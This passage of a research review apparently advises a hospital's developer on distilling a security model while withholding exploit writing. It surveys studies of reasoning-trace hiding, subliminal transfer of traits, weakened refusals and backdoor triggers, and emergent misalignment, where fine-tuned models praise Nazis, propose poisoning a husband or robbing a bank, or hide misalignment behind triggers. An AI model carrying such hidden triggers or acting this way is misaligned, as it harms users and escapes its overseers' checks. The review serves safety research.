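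OpenAI reports no score on the defensive work itself, which is the most important omission for judging whether summaries can limit a student to that work. Summaries may have lowered the student's defensive skill as much as its offensive skill, making it weaker overall but no narrower. OpenAI used a single starting model and plans to try other students and training procedures. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells access to its models and forbids customers to train rivals on their outputs. That interest isn't evidence against the numbers, but someone without it should repeat the experiment.

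Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained students on summaries from commercial models and report that the students still recovered "nontrivial capability". They argue that the usual test is too kind to the provider, because it uses a passive student, one that gives every example equal weight. An adaptive student gives more weight to the examples that help it most. If v is the value of an example, meaning roughly how much training on it lowers the student's loss on the target task, then the adaptive student weights the example in proportion to

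exp(η × v)

where η sets how selective it is. With η at 1, an example with a value of 2 gets about seven times the weight of one with a value of 0.

When the teachers had altered their outputs to be harder to learn from, adaptive students were roughly 50% more accurate than passive ones on two sets of mathematics problems. A test of how much skill a set of summaries can pass on should therefore include an adaptive student.

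### Removing the working altogether

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways to make a teacher's outputs less useful for distillation. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, responded to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 general requests. Jiang switched off its separate reasoning mode, so the only visible working was the explanation in each response. Jiang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full responses and another on responses with the explanations removed, which left only the result for mathematics and only the code for programming.

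| Test | Student, full responses | Student, working removed | Teacher, full responses | Teacher, working removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67.8 | 31.4 | 78.4 | 12.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 91.5 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 91.5 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.20 | 7.74 | 8.44 | 8.26 |

The student's mathematics score fell by more than half, while its programming score rose by four problems out of 164, which is probably due to chance. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method by imitating the finished program.

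No other defence had much effect on mathematics or programming. When another model reworded the responses as freely as it could, the student scored 69.4 on MATH-500, slightly higher than when it trained on the originals. When Jiang replaced 30% of the responses with deliberately wrong ones, the student scored 66.6. This fits what Li, Cao and colleagues found, that students tolerate many errors in their training data.

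The drop to 31.4 is probably damage rather than a successful limit. Jiang says only that 31.4 is "substantially worse" than the original model's score and doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so the share of the gap closed can't be calculated. If the student had started at 50, the share would be 0.63 for the full responses and −0.65 for the stripped ones. If it had started at 70, even the full responses would have lowered its score.

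In either case, the student was worse at mathematics after training than before. Jiang attributes this to the stripped responses, which taught it to skip the intermediate steps. The ability may therefore still be latent, but Jiang didn't run a relearning test.

The teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when the working was removed, which raises another doubt. Jiang generated the teacher's responses once and then deleted the working from them, so about 78.4% should still have ended in the right result. The fall suggests that the deletion removed many of the results too, or that the marking program couldn't recognise them. If so, the student learned partly from broken answers, and its score is weaker evidence of the effect of hiding the reasoning. In Griot and colleagues' most comparable run, which used Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, the student trained on answers alone scored only 6.7 points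 below the one trained on full traces, though on easier and more varied questions.

### A limit on the type of task

Hiding the reasoning seems to hold a student back most where the answer shows little of how to reach it. The result of a calculation shows almost nothing of the method, while a short program shows nearly all of it. Tasks within the same subject can differ in this way. In the hospital's scope, a patch is code that a student can learn from directly, but a log-analysis answer may be only a time and an address, and a ranking answer only an ordered list. Training on answers alone would therefore probably harm log analysis and ranking, which the hospital wants, more than patching and exploit writing.

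Exploits are also code, but OpenAI's student models wrote better ones after training on full traces. Both results can be right, because HumanEval+ problems require short functions, while a browser exploit can take a long search with many failed attempts. The amount of work that the answer doesn't show probably matters more than whether the answer is code. But finding a subtle flaw to patch it takes the same kind of search, so if hiding the traces holds students back on the hardest exploits, it should also hold them back on the hardest patches.

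Allouah and colleagues' framework points to a way of aiming at a subject instead. The teacher's best reply to an adaptive student is to make each output less likely the more it would help:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λ × v)

where λ sets the strength. The value v can stand for anything, so a developer could define it as help with exploit writing. Allouah and colleagues experimented only with mathematics, however, and the patching examples that help most with exploits may also be the ones that teach the most about patching.

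All of this concerns sequence distillation. On-policy distillation involves no teacher's trace to hide, yet the student can still learn how the teacher reasons.

### The cost to people who need the reasoning

People also read traces to supervise a model. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to follow what an autonomous process is doing. O'Shei admits that the trace isn't always reliable, but says that it is often the earliest sign that a process is going wrong, and that without it somebody may notice only after the process has deleted something. OpenAI also values traces for oversight. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

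The protection can have other drawbacks for customers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's newer models discard their stored reasoning if a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, for instance to shorten it. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can lower the quality of the answer.

A licensor could try to keep traces readable while making them harder to learn from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes putting each intermediate conclusion before the working that supports it. People can follow an argument in that order, and may even find it easier. A student that imitates it has to state each conclusion before doing the work, which language models do badly. The experiment with shuffled steps gives some reason to expect this to hold a student back, but it would do this in every subject that needs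 reasoning. Rewriting can also make the text worse for people. Allouah and colleagues found that one rewriting method could significantly reduce the quality of the traces.

A developer who distils its own model can avoid part of this drawback. It can leave the traces out of the training set but still let its reviewers read them, which helps the reviewers find answers that fall outside the scope. The finished student is harder to supervise, though, because a model trained only on answers will tend to give no reasoning. The hospital's staff will then have no working to check when it classifies a server as safe.

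Before accepting that, the hospital's developer should find out whether hiding the reasoning makes the student narrower. A pilot could train one student on full traces, one on summaries, one on answers alone and one on full traces from an unrelated subject. The developer would test each student on the kept and withheld sets with small and large token budgets, and again after a little reinforcement learning. Suppose training on summaries instead of full traces lowers the share of the gap closed from 0.7 to 0.5 on the kept set and from 0.4 to 0.28 on the withheld set. Both shares have fallen by about 30%, so the student is weaker but has about the same balance of skills, a result the developer could have got by stopping the training early.

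## Choosing the student and the training signal

The hospital's developer could now delete every training example that mentions exploits, but a student can still pick up characteristics of its teacher that no reader would find in the text. How much it picks up depends partly on which model the developer chooses as the student, and on whether that student trains on the teacher's text or on its output probabilities.

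### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the Cloud team's best-known experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love a certain animal.
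2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the instruction about the animal, and then ask for its favourite animal.

In one version, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student of a wolf-loving teacher named them in 50.4%.

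The filter cannot catch the preference because no single sequence contains it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that some of it lies in how often the teacher writes each number. They recorded the first number in each of a teacher's 10,000 sequences, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia, a family of small open models, students trained on the random sequences acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's sequences. In OLMo, another family, the figure was 5 to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more there.

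### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a liking for owls that did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its tendency to write certain numbers is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. The teacher and student start with both weights at 0. Suppose making the teacher like owls changes its weights to *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, which also raises its number tendency to 0.4. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers until its own *a* + *b* reaches 0.4. Both weights affect the sum equally, so each rises to 0.2, and the student ends up with two thirds of the teacher's liking for owls. In a student of different origin, the number tendency might instead be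 *a* − *b*. The same training would then end at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = −0.2, and the student would like owls less than before.

The general argument has the same form. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*, its outputs differ by roughly *J d*, where the matrix *J* contains how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights in proportion to *Jᵀ J d*. The dot product of this step and *d* is proportional to ‖*J d*‖², which can't be negative. So whatever the training text is about, the step can't move the student away from the teacher overall. It could still move the student away on a particular trait, and the argument holds only for small changes.

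A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector in the teacher, and that fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. Undoing that part of the change from fine-tuning removed more than half of the student's new preference. The vectors were specific to each model. Adding one usually helped a model predict numbers written by a biased copy of itself, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

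### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. When they varied the add-on's rank, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Little passed at much lower or higher ranks, and nothing passed under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

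They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. Their Qwen student with a preference for wolves had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which introduces the model by name. When they removed that prompt for the test, the student named wolves 12.9% of the time, down from 50.4%. Switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt largely removed the effect for the animals they tested this way. The preference seems to have become tied to text that was present throughout the student's training. Evaluators may therefore miss a trait unless they test the student with both the system prompt from its training and the one its users will have.

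The claim about full fine-tuning has not held up. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer without LoRA, and concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, one that scales each weight's update separately. Tang and colleagues then produced the effect in a Pythia model with full fine-tuning and a non-adaptive optimiser, at a higher learning rate. An inverted U can also appear when every rank trains at the same learning rate on the same 10,000 examples, because different ranks work best with different learning rates and amounts of data. LoRA may well make the effect easier to produce, but a developer can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

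The same channel that passes on a harmless trait, such as a favourite animal, can also pass on a weakened tendency to refuse. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) used steering to make two teachers comply with harmful requests, then trained students with the same base models on the teachers' answers to at most 1,000 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests and its student with 60, while a student of the unaltered teacher complied with 6. The effect was weaker in Llama-2, whose student complied with 5 requests when the teacher complied with 45, and with 33 when the teacher complied with 97. These figures measure willingness, which is a trait rather than a capability, so a hospital's student could become readier to attempt an exploit without becoming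 any better at writing one.

### Transfer between different models

A shared base is not strictly necessary either. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column of the table covers only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the preference |
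|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts are well above chance, so the effect does transfer between models, but it is much weaker. Some of the strongest cross-model results came from students trained for so long that their general language ability had declined.

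Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise says transfer across models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. A filter can remove every mention of Reagan and still leave small differences in wording and emphasis that any model would associate with him, whereas a model of different origin would pick up much less from how often the teacher writes a number such as 347.

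Preferences pass between different models even more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token. They removed mentions of the animal from the text, but a preference for bears still passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference from that teacher than from one made from the student's own base model. Much of this transfer was direct leakage, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer dropped sharply when teacher and student came from the same model, and almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

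### Skills through unrelated text

All of this concerns traits, but a developer who wants to withhold exploit writing will care more about whether skills can pass in the same way.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill that the student already had weakly, counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words. They trained a teacher to do this well and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions. They removed anything about counting letters or spelling, then trained a student with the same base model on the remaining text. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, closing 48% of the gap to the teacher's 95.2%. With a different LoRA setting, accuracy rose only to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, gained nothing from the teacher's text, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

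To get a skill that the student could not already have, the researchers created a small neural network with random weights and taught the teacher to predict its outputs. Each problem has four numbers as input and four as output, and the rule connecting them is not in any model's pre-training data. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered everyday instructions, and the researchers removed all digits from this text. They scored the students by R², the fraction of the variation in the outputs that the students' predictions explain.

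| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best straight-line formula | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0.00 |

The student therefore learned part of a new skill from probabilities on unrelated words, but none of it from text. The text did teach the student to answer with four numbers, which the original model had almost never done. The transfer was weaker with two other random networks. The contrast with letter counting suggests that unrelated text can bring out a latent skill more easily than it can teach a new one, although two tasks are limited evidence.

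### Benchmark knowledge through numbers

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that teachers passed benchmark knowledge to their students, even through number sequences. The researchers trained the teachers on questions from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The teachers then continued number sequences or answered general-knowledge prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. The students trained on 3,000 of these outputs, without LoRA, and the data contained no test questions.

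The table shows accuracy for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, which learned from text written by Qwen3-1.7B. The control teacher is Qwen3-1.7B without training on the test.

| | GPQA Diamond | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained teacher | 56.57 | 80.63 |
| Student before distillation | 26.26 | 50.00 |
| After numbers from the control teacher | 28.28 | 47.44 |
| After numbers from the trained teacher | 29.80 | 56.31 |
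| After Dolly answers from the control teacher | 26.26 | 49.23 |
| After Dolly answers from the trained teacher | 31.31 | 57.25 |

The GPQA results are too noisy to support the claim. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 25%, the score expected from guessing, has a standard error of about 3 points. The four students trained on numbers gained between 2 and 4 points, or four to eight questions each. The smallest student also gained 2 points from the control teacher's numbers, so its gains from the two teachers differ by three questions.

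The ARC results for this student are firmer. ARC has 1,172 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The student gained 6.3 points from the trained teacher's numbers and ended 8.9 points above the control teacher's student. All four forms of distillation produced gains of at least 5 points. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the standard errors don't include the variation between runs.

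The Gemma models showed no such gain. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that these students were already too good at ARC to improve visibly. That fits the larger model, which started at 89.42%, above its teacher, but not the smaller one, which started almost 11 points below its teacher and gained only 0.17 points from the numbers.

It is also unclear what the Qwen student learned. Its teacher was trained to answer with a single letter, and the test compares the probabilities the student gives to the option letters. A student that only became less biased towards one letter would score higher without knowing any more science. Having the student write its answers in words could show whether it learned science or only lost some of that bias. The two Qwen models also differ in size and therefore in starting weights, so the argument from a shared starting point doesn't explain the result.

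### Hidden triggers through text and logits

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The teachers refused if the prompt contained a nonsense word, a certain number or a certain combination of common words, and otherwise answered normally. The students never saw these refusals. The table shows how often each student refused when the trigger was the combination of common words, the version of the backdoor that passed most strongly to students.

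| Student | Before distillation | After Dolly text | After Dolly logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Across all the triggers, students trained on text refused no more often than the original models. The differences in the last column are far larger than plausible sampling error.

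Text and logits differ so much here because a sampled answer contains only the tokens the teacher produced. Suppose the teacher has a one in 10,000 chance of refusing an ordinary prompt. We would expect 0.3 refusals in 3,000 answers, so the text will probably contain none. The logits contain that small probability for all 3,000 prompts, and any change in it when one of the trigger words appears.

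But with enough text, a backdoor can pass without logits, though much more slowly. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to reply in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then had them write number sequences. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts. A student that saw only the text of 4.5 million sequences peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. None of these students used French when the name was a man's.

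Training on a teacher's text also passes on a backdoor easily if the prompts contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, gave teachers from three model families a backdoor that made them refuse whenever the string "tq" appeared. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. With "tq" at the end of the prompt, the Qwen students refused 95% of the time after training on both text and logits, 62% after training on text alone, and about 10% after training on the same prompts without a teacher. In Llama and Gemma, students trained without a teacher refused on 87 to 93% of triggered prompts. Those students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples, so checking the teacher would not have helped.

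The students' backdoors also differed from their teachers'. Sumit and colleagues measured selectivity, the refusal rate on "tq" minus the average rate on six other two-letter strings. The Qwen teachers refused on nearly any string at the end of a prompt, so their selectivity was 0.005. Their students refused on the wrong strings only 44% of the time, which raised selectivity to 0.513. The Gemma teachers often refused when "tq" was in the middle of a prompt, but their students rarely did. An auditor who knew a teacher's trigger and tried it in only one position could miss the student's version.

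When none of the prompts contained the trigger, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family, even with logits. Mansurov and colleagues found 85.5%, but the two groups scored refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal. Mansurov and colleagues had a language model count refusals in any wording, and when they searched for the exact sentence instead, every student scored 0%. The choice of trigger matters too, since Sumit and colleagues used "tq", which is rare, while Mansurov and colleagues' strongest trigger used words that were common in the training data.

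The backdoor results probably overstate how well training on text alone would withhold exploit writing. The teacher writes exploits only when asked, much as a backdoored teacher refuses only on "tq", so the text will contain no exploits if no permitted prompt requests one. But the text will still contain many of the steps used in writing exploits, because patching uses them too, whereas the refusal on "tq" has nothing in common with the teacher's ordinary answers.

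### Finance without the censorship

The best evidence for selective transfer in a practical setting comes from CTGT, a company that sells such models. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) describe training GPT-OSS-120B, an open American model, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens some political subjects. They wanted to know whether the student would learn the censorship along with the financial skill.

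They measured it with matched pairs of questions. One pair was about the causes of the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and of the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The teacher attributed the first largely to weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. For the second, it cited Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. Four language models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap is the score on the China question minus the score on the matching question, so a model that is cautious about all famines doesn't count as censored.

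| Model | Average gap on 76 political pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training on the teacher's text | −1.39 |

The student acquired none of the teacher's censorship. The shared-base condition would predict this, since the two models have different origins and the student learned from text about another subject.

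The experiment is weaker evidence that distillation transferred the skill without the trait. Yu and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-OSS-120B on its own corrected reasoning, without DeepSeek, and it did equally well on financial reasoning in every run. The financial ability may therefore have already been latent in the student, in which case the experiment doesn't show that any skill came from the teacher. Political censorship is also much less related to finance than exploit writing is to patching. CTGT has a commercial interest in reassuring customers about Chinese teacher models, but it has published the questions and scoring code, so others can repeat the measurement.

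### Making the choice

For the hospital, the safer starting point is a student of different origin from the teacher that already does badly on exploit tasks and is trained only on the teacher's text. However, a teacher of different origin can teach poorly, and text conveys less of the wanted skill than logits do. This setup also doesn't stop the student from learning skills that the permitted answers teach openly. To measure what the answers pass on without showing it openly, the developer can use the control from Mansurov and colleagues and train a second student on answers to the same prompts from a version of the teacher without the withheld skill. If both students score the same on exploit tasks, the teacher's own exploit skill probably contributed little.

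| Choice | What it lets through | How sure we are |
|---|---|---|
| Student from the teacher's base | Preferences, weakened refusals and some latent skill, even through unrelated text | Very sure for preferences; less so for skills, which researchers have tested on few tasks |
| Student from a different base | Usually much less through numbers; opinions can still pass through ordinary prose, and preferences through logits | Fairly sure that less passes; unsure for skills, because the ARC gain in Qwen is unexplained |
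| Text only | What the text openly teaches, some traits and some latent skill; hidden triggers rarely, unless the prompts contain them or the data is very large | Fairly sure |
| Logits | More hidden behaviour than text, including triggers and part of a new skill | Sure that they can pass more; unsure how much would pass in a commercial distillation |
| LoRA | Traits, from as few as 10,000 examples, with a strength that varies by rank and system prompt | Very sure |
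| Full fine-tuning | Traits as well, though perhaps less readily | Fairly sure that it is no barrier; unsure how it compares with a well-tuned LoRA |

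## Containing side effects when narrow training spreads

Training a student on one subject can change how it behaves on other subjects. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

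Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise Nazis and recommend that AI enslave humans. When the researchers complained to it about a husband, it suggested baking him muffins containing antifreeze.

After this narrow training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is fairer. Without the training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave them less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the researchers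 asked it for code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the two control datasets in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the flawed code was apparently harmful as training data only when nobody had asked for the flaws. Betley's team suggested that a requested flaw doesn't imply a malicious author.

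### How reliably it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 new test prompts. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can do some damage. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models it tested, but its two open models are also that large.

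Small models can still become misaligned when trained on other data. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and got misaligned answers to 4% of general questions, compared with 1.3% after secure code. After training on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, the rate was between 20 and 26%. The failed replications are therefore probably due more to the insecure code than to the models' small size. Schreiber and Goldstein's own results fit this explanation, since reckless medical advice made all 12 of their models misaligned, although their test questions about harm overlap with that advice.

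The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every version became misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the one trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank.

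They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, some of which match recognisable concepts. They searched 2.1 million directions for those that had become more active after the bad training. Adding one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour.

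Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models. Adding a single direction to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they traced the directions to web documents about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads, which move information between tokens, were in the same places in every misaligned model. Models seem to learn to imitate bad characters in pre-training, and a small amount of bad data seems to be enough to bring them out. Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, whose scores seem to carry too little information to teach a new character.

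Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave more broadly, even though a model that misbehaved only when writing code would fit the data just as well. Kaczér and colleagues describe a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one field, and is also more stable. A plausible reason is that the narrow version must also learn when to misbehave, and the training data contains no examples from other fields that would penalise the general version. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in search of a narrow solution, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned.

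*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes explanations based on personas and looks instead at how similarly the original model treats different data. If that is right, the student may treat two subjects as similar even when they seem unrelated to the person writing the scope.

### What this means for a scope

The subject of the training data does not determine how far a trait will spread. A reviewer would have classed all 6,000 of Betley's examples as programming, but the damage appeared even in advice about marriage. For the hospital, the risk comes from examples that look permitted. If the teacher writes patches with unnoticed flaws, its answers will resemble the insecure-code dataset, and a filter for exploits will not remove them.

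These experiments do not show that capabilities spread in the same way. GPT-4o could already write a hostile answer, and the training changed how often it did. Strengthening one internal direction can't give a student a skill it lacks. Bad training can also make a model less capable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports that emergently misaligned models could not be used as teachers because they had become too poor at mathematics. Mathematics prompts do raise programming scores, but probably because the two subjects use similar reasoning. If a student has a latent ability to write exploits, a general shift towards bad behaviour could still make it more likely to use that ability.

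### Mixing in ordinary data and penalising change

One remedy is to mix ordinary examples into the training data, so that a student that turns hostile in general does badly on part of it. Another is to penalise the student for moving away from the original model:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(student, original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kaczér and colleagues compared these with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of numbers show the average percentage of misaligned answers across their four bad datasets. A high number in the second column means the student still learned what the data taught. The last column shows accuracy on a harmless new skill, arithmetic in which the symbols have swapped meanings. Each result comes from a single run.

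| Remedy | General questions | Subject of the training data | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 |
| Penalty for change | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 |

The team selected ordinary examples that an aligned model predicts well and misaligned models predict badly, then dropped any refusals. The misaligned models were trained on other fields, so a developer wouldn't need to know what kind of bad data to expect. Randomly chosen data was easier to prepare, but the student gave more incoherent answers as the team added more of it.

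The penalty stopped the student from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. Kaczér and colleagues calculate it on the training examples, so it limits the wanted change as much as the unwanted one. The effect varies by task, and a student trained with the penalty answered questions in Faroese slightly better than one trained without it. A developer could instead calculate the penalty only on prompts outside the scope, which would not interfere with learning the intended task. But the protection may not last. Soligo and colleagues found that after training with such a penalty, a little more training without it was enough for the misalignment to become general.

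Mixing can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on blends of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the blend was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But with only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as Python strings. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all containing fish. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

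A developer could try to repair the student afterwards with further training. Wang and colleagues report that 200 ordinary examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string, though only 0.41% of the time. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also appeared to realign a model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers removed this difference, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

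Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, since their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where general misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task on average.

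### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a stranger remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote solutions to math problems in Spanish, in capital letters, because they wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training. The model then answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

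The instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose the model would normally give the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 6.6 bits. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits, so training on that word changes the weights very little. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns them.

For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each. Schreiber and Goldstein reported that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to roughly 3%. The effect was much weaker in the 7-billion-weight model that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

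The drawback of inoculation is that the trait stays in the model, tied to the request. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the instruction again. They often gave it even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites a test in which inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply when directly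 asked for the behaviour.

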